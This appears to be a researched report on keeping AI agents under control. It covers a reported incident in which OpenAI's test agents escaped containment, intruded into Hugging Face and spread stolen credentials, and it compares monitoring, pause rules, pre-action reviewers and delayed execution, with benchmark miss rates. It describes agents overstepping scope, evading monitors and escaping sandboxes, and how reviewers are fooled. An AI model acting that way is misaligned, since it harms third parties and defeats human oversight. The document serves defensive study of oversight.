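| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network; responders trace it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
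| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and resumes testing on July 7 |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access; OpenAI does not know its agents are involved |
| July 19 | A security tool raises an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later |
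| July 20 | Investigators find evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the intrusion | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, and tells the public the next day |

The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 UTC on July 11. OpenAI's alert came more than eight days later, almost six days after the intrusion had ended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. When OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials during its investigation on July 20, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

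The July 19 alert came at 12:03, early enough to limit harm inside OpenAI, where agents were still active, but responders did not begin stopping the runs until 17:37. At 14:43, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself. At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

Stopping the agents also took several steps. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym runs on July 20 and reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with that family of research models. It then found one more version running and shut it down on July 29. Anyone who plans on stopping an agent within a minute may be assuming that somebody already knows where every copy is running.

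The harm at Hugging Face compounded, at least at first. The agents posted live credentials to their message board 26 minutes after the first disclosure, so every other agent on the board could use them. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Forlini quotes METR as saying that hundreds of agents were using one agent's method within hours. About 700 eventually took part. OpenAI calculates that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level control across several.

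noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that Hugging Face counted 1,135 actions by the agents on July 10, 7,677 on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. These counts are a poor measure of harm, because the agents copied private source code on July 13, the quietest day. For planning, the nearly sevenfold jump in one day matters more than whether the growth was exponential, because anyone who expected the July 10 pace to continue would have badly underestimated the next day's activity.

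### Missing detection and unheeded signals

Two separate failures let the intrusion happen and continue, and one was a lack of detection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already used monitors that read models' chains of thought on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but did not run them on these evaluations. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking a third party with a leaked credential, "potentially outside intended scope", and carried on.

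The other failure was that people saw warning signs and acted on them only partly or not at all. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the signals of late May and June 27. If OpenAI had judged its monitoring by detection alone, June 27 would have counted as a success, since the alert came 13 days before the intrusion and responders correctly traced its cause. The response failed when people decided what to do about the alert. More monitors would have given the same people more alerts to assess in the same way.

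It is less certain that stopping the run on June 27 would have prevented the intrusion. On July 5, OpenAI shut down the compromised service, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the route they had used, but agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the rebuilt service coming online. Stopping a run gives the company time to investigate, but whether the problem returns depends on what it learns. The people who traced the June alert had already connected it to the message board, yet OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the board or how much it mattered. Had they known, they might have kept the tests off for longer.

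OpenAI described its responsibility slightly differently in two documents it published the same day. It conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in the summary that they "should have". Outsiders have little other evidence about the period of these early signals, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to 13.

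Hugging Face had a similar problem. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems produced signals during the attack, but the signals were not raised in priority as they should have been, so nobody understood the whole attack while it was happening. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. OpenAI's alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, also came on weekends. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

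Its staff also lost time unexpectedly when they asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team switched to a model it could run on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Few companies would think to allow for such a delay when estimating triage time.

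Raftari compares this case with incidents at Anthropic and concludes that, in addition to missing data, the companies had no reliable way to turn evidence into an alert that required someone to interrupt the agents or look more closely. Raftari proposes deciding before a run begins what thresholds should trigger a review or a stop, and testing how often those thresholds would stop harmless work. That seems right for June 27, when the people on call had an accurate account of the activity but no rule for how to respond.

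OpenAI estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day would have been ample time to respond, even at the pace of July 19. But OpenAI had already used its findings from the investigation to make the monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. The monitor should therefore catch this incident, and the estimate is little evidence of how it would do on a different one. The estimate also leaves out how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in those weeks, which affects how seriously staff would have taken the page. Even if they had taken it seriously, paging staff doesn't in itself stop the agents, as June 27 showed.

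### OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule

OpenAI has since changed what staff must do when they are unsure. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system surfacing concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

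If both stages take their full time, an hour passes between when the monitor surfaces the activity and the decision to pause. The total delay also includes the time between the action and its surfacing, and the time the pause takes to reach every running agent. Surfacing may be quick, because simple detectors check the model's internal activity continuously as it writes and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough investigators. The most severe alerts may also go out well before the 30 minutes are up.

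On June 27 the run continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, and their investigation had just confirmed that the activity was real. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and a scan inside the research network might not have ranked that high.

How well the rule works depends on how the harm develops over time. It works well for corrupted records, because an hour's delay adds an hour's worth of corrections. It comes too late for a published secret, and it would interrupt people unnecessarily for a spoiled draft. If the bank can recall a payment only within 60 minutes, the two half hours use up the whole window. The same rule would leave plenty of time if the bank allowed a day.

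For compounding harm, the doubling time matters most. An hour's delay increases the harm by about 6% if it doubles every 12 hours, but multiplies it by 64 if it doubles every 10 minutes. The events at Hugging Face fall in between. A pause at 05:38 on July 11, an hour after the first disclosure, would have been too late to keep the stolen credentials off the message board, but ten and a half hours before the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, which led to most of the damage.

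Pausing also has drawbacks. OpenAI can usually restart a paused test later and lose only some time and computing. The kitchen company might accept a pause for an agent tidying its customer records, but not for one bringing the shop back online during an outage, when every minute of the pause loses orders. Pausing by default makes most sense when the pause would do little damage and the suspected harm would be growing fast.

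When harm grows too quickly for a person to decide in time, software has to decide instead. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitoring for its newer Astra models that automatically stops potentially unauthorised activity. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be asked to review the action before the agent continues, while a task run through the API simply stops. This removes the half-hour human response time, but OpenAI warns that it will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. For its research runs, OpenAI hopes eventually to have fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, and it is building a way to end an evaluation if the people it pages do not respond. Until that exists, the 30-minute rule depends on someone answering the page.

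### When nobody knows the curve in advance

This may require knowledge that companies don't have. Nobody could have drawn H(d) for the Hugging Face intrusion in May, since OpenAI did not expect its agents to reach Hugging Face. Even for routine work, companies partly have to guess how much harm a corrupted record or an annoyed customer causes.

To choose a monitor, though, the company only needs to know whether the tolerable delay is longer than its response time, so a rough bound is often enough. If a response takes two hours, it makes no difference whether the tolerable delay for a spoiled draft is three days or three weeks. Precision matters only when the two times are close, and then it is safer to speed up the response or check the action before it runs.

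Some bounds are already written down, such as the recall window in the bank's terms and the number of days before the shop software purges deleted records, which is in its settings. The company can create others by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent can pay out no more than €10,000 a day, a day's undetected mistakes can lose at most €10,000 in payments. If it can send only 20 emails an hour, a bad mailing to 3,000 customers would take more than six days, so the harm would grow steadily instead of happening all at once, and someone who checks after an hour would find 20 bad emails. The limit also slows down every legitimate mailing, so the company might apply it only to messages with attachments.

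The company can also measure response times in a drill, by planting a harmless fake invoice on a Saturday evening and recording how long each stage takes. A few drills won't reveal the slowest case, but they will probably show that it is slower than anyone had assumed. The time to harm is harder to measure, because the next attack could be faster than any seen so far. Plant engineers allow for this kind of uncertainty by using only half the process safety time. A company that knows less about its agents than an engineer knows about a reactor should probably leave a larger margin.

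If there is no usable bound on how long an action's harm can go undetected, the cautious default is to treat the harm as immediate and check the action before it runs. Using this default for everything would bring back the problem of reviewing every action, so the company has to relax it as evidence builds up. After a few hundred supplier payments, the company will know how its bank handles recalls and can move those payments to a slower kind of review. It should wait longer before relaxing checks on access rights, because a long run of harmless grants is weak evidence of how fast harm would spread from the first misused one.

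A bound is also only as reliable as whatever enforces it. Before July, OpenAI could reasonably have argued that its agents could do little harm to outsiders because their test environment had no direct connection to the internet. That bound failed because the agents got past the controls that enforced it. The kitchen company's daily payment limit is more reliable if the bank enforces it than if it is a setting on a server where the agent can run commands.

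## Reviewing an action before it runs

If an action would cause harm immediately, or if nobody can tell how fast the harm would grow, a reviewer has to judge the action before it takes effect. Two widely used coding agents now let an AI model do this instead of the user. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code as a research preview in March 2026 and opened it to all users in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April.

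### One action, step by step

Suppose a developer at the kitchen company asks Claude Code to "tidy up the old product photos", and the agent proposes a command that deletes a whole folder from the company's cloud storage. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation sets out a fixed order of checks for such a command, and the first check that applies determines what happens.

The first check is a set of fixed rules, which the company can write to allow a command, refuse it or ask the user about it, depending on the command's text. A rule against deleting anything from that storage would block the deletion at this stage. Fixed rules are fast and predictable, and they work for network access as well as for commands. A sample configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* blocks every request to pastebin.com, a public text-sharing site, and allows requests to OpenAI's own domains. But a rule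 can allow far more than its writer intended. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" also allows anything a Python script can do, so Claude Code suspends rules that broad while auto mode is on.

Claude Code skips review for edits to files in the project folder and for most actions that only read data. In Codex, a command that can run within the sandbox's limits runs without review, but the agent has to request approval to open a blocked network connection or write outside its permitted folders.

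Deleting the photos affects cloud storage, so the command goes to the classifier, which blocks mass deletion there by default. The developer could override the block by approving the deletion, but would have to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. The instruction to "tidy up" includes neither, so the classifier should block the command.

The agent then receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and looks for a safer approach. In this case, it might list the photos and ask which ones to delete. Codex's agent receives the reviewer's reasoning and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. It must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask the user.

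The two systems differ in what they leave unreviewed and in what they do when a review fails.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer never sees | Most reads, and edits in the project folder except to protected files | Anything the sandbox already permits |
| If the reviewer gives no verdict | The action does not run | The agent learns that the review timed out, and that this alone does not make the action unsafe |
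| After repeated refusals | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions again | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the agent's current turn |
| If the user disagrees with a refusal | The user can approve the action so that the agent may retry it | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer checks again and may still refuse |

The limits on refusals exist because an agent that keeps trying may eventually succeed. If a reviewer missed 17% of harmful actions and judged each attempt independently, an agent that tried five versions of a harmful command would get at least one through about 61% of the time. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure is probably lower. When Claude Code runs unattended, nobody is there to take over approvals. Anthropic's engineers originally had the process end at the limit, but according to the current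 documentation, the agent now continues without the blocked action.

### Reviewer fatigue

Both companies built these reviewers because people had largely stopped reviewing. Claude Code users approve nearly every permission prompt, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People may read a plan more carefully because it describes the whole job in plain language, although they can also reject one for reasons unrelated to safety.

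Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among OpenAI's staff. Without an automatic reviewer, these users would often have no reviewer at all.

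Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users had given Codex full access and were running neither the sandbox nor Auto-review. The model tried to point the setting that identifies the user's home folder to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

### Anthropic's comparison of people with the classifier

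For a controlled study published in August 2026, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

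The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, hardly more than the classifier alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people may be a poor backup for the commands that get past it.

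Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate did not change with session length. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the testers' two rates come from different people and don't show whether any individual refused less as they tired. Fatigue also can't explain all the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

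The test environment limits what the study can show about real work. The testers had none of their own code or data at risk, so they may have read commands less carefully than a developer whose company's database could be wiped. But people who know someone is evaluating them may also take more care than usual. The result is good evidence against asking people to approve a stream of routine commands, but much weaker evidence about a finance manager who receives two payment requests a day. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but notes that it still missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

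Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The comparison used the 0-to-10 harm scale described earlier and a second score for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that scored 7 or more for harm and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

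These sessions involved real stakes, but they were not a random sample because they included only those that Anthropic's systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. If those systems flag more trivial sessions in auto mode, perhaps because those sessions contain blocked attempts, serious harm will make up a smaller share of flagged auto mode sessions even if it is just as common overall. Users also choose their own mode, and the two groups may do different work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it cannot show how much.

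Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, including whether a repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. Apollo retested the classifier with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

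Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These include the attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the result on unseen attacks better indicates how it will handle new ones. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses and made them more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### What Auto-review catches

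In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, the agent found a safer way to continue after four of Auto-review's seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

OpenAI's real traffic contains few dangerous actions, so Trębacz and colleagues measured safety on datasets supplemented with synthetic cases. Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions, which include unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of actions prompted by hostile instructions hidden in the agent's material (prompt injection). The 99.3% figure covers only attacks that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, and it drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they were not serious enough to refuse, and that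 researchers often agreed.

On a third test, the hard version of MonitoringBench, recall was 96.1%. A run counts as caught if Auto-review would refuse any action in it, even one that comes after the damage. This figure therefore measures how often Auto-review detects something wrong, which may be more often than it prevents the harm.

OpenAI cautions that Auto-review does not guarantee security. During testing, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. It also does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model can make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not review actions. OpenAI recommends other monitoring for that risk, including monitoring the model's reasoning.

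Trajectory Labs tested both products against prompt injection for Anthropic, running 72 scenarios ten times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% under Auto-review, so the reviewer prevented roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would have worked. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the checks switched off. The models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, so the test provides almost no evidence of how well the classifier works. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, so its figure may have changed.

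### AmPermBench and ambiguous requests

Auto mode did far worse in an independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), who reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that it allowed 81% of unsafe actions. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, wrote a benchmark called AmPermBench, which has 128 requests for an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. They deliberately left some details vague. For example, one request is to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. For each request, an answer key lists what the agent may change.

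The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected at least one target outside the permitted list, and auto mode allowed 115 of the 142. The classifier did not examine 51 of those 115 because the agent had made them by editing a file in the project folder. For example, when the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored objects, it removed them from the file that listed them. The classifier examined the other 91 unsafe actions and missed 64, or 70%. It also blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it examined, a false alarm rate of 32%.

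Anthropic's own figure of 17% came from 52 actions in real sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so a person had already noticed that something was wrong. AmPermBench instead places permitted and forbidden targets side by side under almost identical names. It also counts file edits that the classifier never sees. Ji and colleagues stress that the two rates are not directly comparable and that theirs does not predict performance in ordinary use.

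The two results do point to the same weakness. Anthropic found that, in the actions its classifier missed, the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) had not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history. AmPermBench consists almost entirely of cases like this. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

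Anthropic's classifier now runs by default on a newer model, Sonnet 5, and can detect whether a destructive Git command puts uncommitted work at risk. Its current rules specifically block changes to a shared computing cluster that go beyond what the user named. But most edits in the project folder still skip the classifier, which is how the earlier file edits got through.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions it examined, or 54%. When the researchers resubmitted those 24 actions in two other tests, it missed 10 in one and 16 in the other. The 54% should be compared with the earlier 70%, since both figures leave out the unreviewed edits, but 24 actions are too few to tell how much of the difference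 is real improvement. Codex's reviewer missed 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35.

Yang and colleagues also found that the reviewers often had no way to know the right answer. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. In one case, the user asked the agent to remove old files from a range of tickets without saying whose files, but the answer key allowed the agent to remove only the user's own.

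The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarm rate fell from 42% to 2%. The miss rate was still 20 to 26% for Codex's reviewer and 20% for Qwen Code's. When the agents redid all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the 384 runs produced an out-of-scope action.

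A stronger reviewer did not help in the same way. It missed at least as many actions in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to one, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer whenever the system asked it to reason at length, and Claude Code blocks any action that gets no verdict. In another test, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions with the stronger model, up from 23.

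The 81% figure therefore reflects vague instructions more than a careless reviewer. The harm would still be real, because a colleague's cancelled job has stopped whether or not anyone wrote a rule to protect it. *AmPermBench*'s vague instructions are also plausible. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes harmless but underspecified instructions as common in this kind of work, and found that agents given such instructions consistently overstepped their limits. Companies can probably prevent more of these mistakes by having users state limits before the agent starts than by adding reviewers. But the improvement may be smaller in practice, because Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, and real users will forget some of the limits.

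### Anthropic's classifier for evaluations

Sometimes a blocked action is reason enough to stop the agent. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The outside company that ran the test environment had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

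Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company introduced to check whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly getting internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Auto mode, by contrast, gives the agent the reason for a refusal and lets it continue. That makes sense when the agent has misread a request and a safer route exists. But an agent trying to break out of a test may use the next attempt to find another way. Ending the task removes that chance, and a false alarm usually loses only one test run, which the company can repeat. The person who gets the alert can also investigate without hurrying to stop the agent, unlike the staff who responded to OpenAI's alerts in June and July.

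Anthropic built a similar classifier for training environments, but had to modify it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so if a block lowers the score, the model may learn to avoid the monitor rather than give up the blocked behaviour.

### Does an irreversible action always call for blocking?

Blocking an irreversible action until a reviewer approves it can prevent harm that nobody could repair later. This works only if the reviewer can recognise the harm from what is visible before the action runs.

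A review can often identify a harmful action before it runs. Inside Anthropic, when Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. The destination was enough to show the problem, and nobody could have reliably recalled the report once it was public.

In other cases the proposed action looks ordinary. Willison imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running its tests. The command that fetches them is a malicious program that sends out all the data it can reach. To a reviewer, the command looks like a routine setup step, and Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop the attack.

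*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark about authorisation in business agents, makes a similar point more formally. It pairs each task in which the agent has permission with a version in which it does not. The initial text is identical in both versions for 140 of the 142 tasks. A reviewer that reads only that text and always gives the same answer to the same input must get one version of each of those pairs wrong, however capable it is. It would have to look up the permission elsewhere to get both right.

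More context can help, but only if the reviewer has been told which rule to apply. Yang and colleagues tested job cancellations in which the command contained only a job's identifier. Even when the request stated the limits, a group of models missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations if they were not shown who owned each job. Adding the output of the agent's earlier lookups reduced this to 4%. But when the request did not state the limits, adding tool outputs across all the tasks did not reduce misses. Anthropic had found that its classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could also read the agent's messages and tool results. It believes this is partly because a longer transcript leaves more room for the agent's own account to influence the verdict. By contrast, the extra context that helped against Apollo's attacks consisted of specific facts about the environment, such as whether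 a repository was public, which give the agent less opportunity to justify its action.

A simple calculation shows how much the reviewer's recall matters. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, r the reviewer's recall and S the loss that a block would prevent. Let f be the false alarm rate, c the cost of a false alarm and w the cost of waiting for the review. Blocking review is worth its cost if

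p × r × S > (1 − p) × f × c + w.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the kitchen company's mailings would leak customer data, and each leak would cost €20,000. A reviewer catches half of these mailings and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. Each false alarm costs €20 of staff time, and delaying a mailing for review costs €1. The review then saves an average of €10 per mailing and costs about €2, so it is worth having, but the company still loses €10 per mailing on average to leaks the reviewer misses. If the reviewer caught only 5% of the leaks, the review would save €1 per mailing and still cost about €2.

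If someone can undo an action, S is only the extra loss from catching the mistake later. For a damaged workspace file, S is close to zero, so auto mode can reasonably skip reviewing such edits. If nobody can undo the action, S is the whole loss, so even a mediocre reviewer may be worth having. But if most harmful versions of an action look harmless beforehand, review is not enough protection, and the company also needs another safeguard, such as a limit on what the agent can reach.

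Reviewers can also give too much weight to reversibility. In one run with clearly stated limits, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 it considered high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it considered medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, it mentioned in its explanation that the action was reversible, limited in scope or small. Approving a minor, reversible action might be acceptable if someone will check it later and can undo it, but the reviewer cannot ensure that anyone will. The user had also excluded the action regardless of its size.

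### Delays, false alarms and the people who see exceptions

Each automatic check makes the agent wait while the request travels to the reviewer and back. If a check took three seconds and 720 of 10,000 actions needed one, the agent would lose 36 minutes. A person who answered each request within a minute would take up to 12 hours. The automatic delay is rarely a problem for an agent tidying code, but it could be for one that has to carry out dozens of steps to bring a shop back online.

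False alarms usually do little harm in ordinary coding, because the agent can try something else. At OpenAI, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it received. Repeated false alarms do more harm in sensitive systems, where there may be only one correct action. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, auto mode's false alarm rate rose from 9% in low-risk settings to 35% in high-risk ones, while its miss rate fell only from 88% to 75%. It became stricter without becoming much better at telling permitted actions from forbidden ones. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk actions that seem authorised, rather than refusing them.

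The usual defence of blocking review is that a fast model can screen every action and leave only the exceptions to people. Based on OpenAI's snapshot, people might get only three questions per 10,000 actions, which would hardly tire them and would leave time to investigate each one.

People who review a screening model's alerts can't catch harmful actions the model doesn't flag, and they can wrongly release some that it does. If the model catches 89% of harmful actions and the reviewer correctly blocks 80% of those, together they stop only 71%. However, the reviewer also clears many of the false alarms.

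Anthropic staff have made this mistake in a related job, checking training environments that automated monitors flag as faulty. In some cases they dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. These staff were not approving individual actions, but reviewing only flagged cases did not make their judgement reliable.

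A company can send a few kinds of action to a person for review, whatever the model would decide. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and its engineers say auto mode does not replace careful human review of critical infrastructure. Claude Code's "ask" rules can require human review for particular commands. The kitchen company might use them for deletions from the production database and grants of administrative access, which are rare enough for someone to read each request properly. Choosing which actions need this review means deciding how to divide reviewers' time.

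If a reviewer is unlikely to recognise a harm, the company can remove the agent's opportunity to cause it. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage if someone misled the agents. The agent that emails price lists needs customers' addresses but not their order histories. Without the histories, it could still attach the wrong file, but the worst possible leak would be smaller.

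## Holding an action for a set time before it takes effect

Delayed execution lets most actions go ahead without anyone approving them, but it prevents harm only if somebody notices the mistake before the hold ends.

### From the queue to the action

Suppose the kitchen company holds every payment to a new supplier for an hour, and at 14:00 its agent asks to pay a new supplier €4,000. The payment software queues the request for release at 15:00 and sends the finance manager the supplier's name, the account number and the invoice. She can cancel the payment until 15:00. If she doesn't, the software either sends the money or lets the request expire, depending on the company's chosen default.

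A cancellation works only if it reaches the system that will carry out the action. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) reports tests in which a worker program had already prepared an action when the order to cancel it arrived. In the two tests that relied on cancellation alone, the worker acknowledged the order and the action took effect anyway. In another test, the software prevented any new expansion of authority, but the prepared action still went through. Only a block in the receiving system itself stopped the action. These few deliberately constructed cases can't show how often cancellations fail in practice. They suggest that the finance manager's cancel button should remove the payment from the bank's queue, because a message telling the agent to stop may come too late.

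Circumstances can also change during the hold. *Right to History* (2026) describes an agent system that repeats its checks when a person approves a held action, because the agent may have lost its permission since the request. The system skips only the rule that triggered the hold, and it reuses the budget it set aside earlier so that it does not charge for the action twice. A payment also needs a check that nobody has paid the invoice by hand during the hold.

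### When nobody answers

If nobody responds in time, the company can treat the silence as consent and run the action, or treat it as refusal and drop the action. The system in *Right to History* treats a timeout as a rejection, which makes its holds much like blocking review with a deadline. The choice matters most when no reviewer is available. For example, if the agent requests a payment at 02:00 with a one-hour hold, and the finance manager starts work at 09:00, the hold ends six hours before the manager starts.

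| | Silence means consent | Silence means refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The payment is correct | The supplier gets the money at 03:00, an hour late | The request expires at 03:00, and someone has to submit it again |
| The payment goes to a fraudster | The money leaves at 03:00 | The money stays in the account |

If held payments go through when no one responds, the hold delays both payments and prevents neither. If they are refused instead, the company is safe from the fraudster but pays no one overnight. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful one loses €4,000. Refusing every unanswered payment saves an average of €4 per payment, so refusal is the better default only if dropping a legitimate payment costs less than about €4. Resubmitting it in the morning may cost less than that, but missing a supplier's deadline could cost far more. A command that wipes the production database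 could cause such a large loss that refusal will usually be the better default.

Treating silence as consent also helps an attacker who can choose when to act. Someone who takes over the agent can submit a payment early on Sunday, and it will go through an hour later if nobody objects. To prevent this, the company could count only working hours toward the delay, so that a payment requested at 02:00 is held until 10:00, an hour after work starts.

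### The value of waiting before an irreversible choice

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper the same year, worked out the value of such a wait for land development that could not be reversed. A planner who compares only today's average estimates may build too soon, because building ends the choice, while waiting leaves both options open as evidence comes in.

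Suppose building in a valley is worth 100 for certain. Leaving it wild is worth either 160 or 20, with equal chances, which averages 90. A planner who has to decide today will build and get 100. If she can wait until she knows the valley's value, she will leave it wild when it is worth 160 and build when it is worth 20, for an average of 130. The difference of 30 is the quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action.

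Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula that, in slightly simplified notation, is

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

B is the later benefit of leaving the land alone (0) or building on it (1), θ is whatever the planner does not yet know, and E is the average over the possibilities. In the first term, the planner learns θ before choosing, which gives 130 in the valley. In the second, she chooses based on the averages and gets 100. The difference is never negative, because she can ignore useless information. It also does not depend on her disliking risk.

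The formula leaves out what she loses by waiting. If a delay costs her 40 in income, she should build at once, even though the information is worth 30.

Waiting is also worthless if the decision-maker learns nothing from it. The OECD makes this point about ignorance that no further research can resolve, and Fisher adds that information has value only if the decision-maker can still act on it. Holding the payment from 14:00 to 15:00 therefore helps only if a clerk compares the invoice with the order during that hour and has the power to cancel the payment if it is fraudulent.

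### How long to hold a payment

Let p again be the chance that an action is harmful, and U the loss the company avoids by cancelling a harmful one. Let q(d) be the chance that a review catches a harmful action within a hold of length d. Without a hold, the company loses p × U on average. With a hold, it avoids that loss only when the action is harmful and someone catches it in time, so it saves p × q(d) × U. It pays the cost of delay, C(d), on every held action, including all the harmless ones. A hold is therefore worthwhile if

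p × q(d) × U > C(d).

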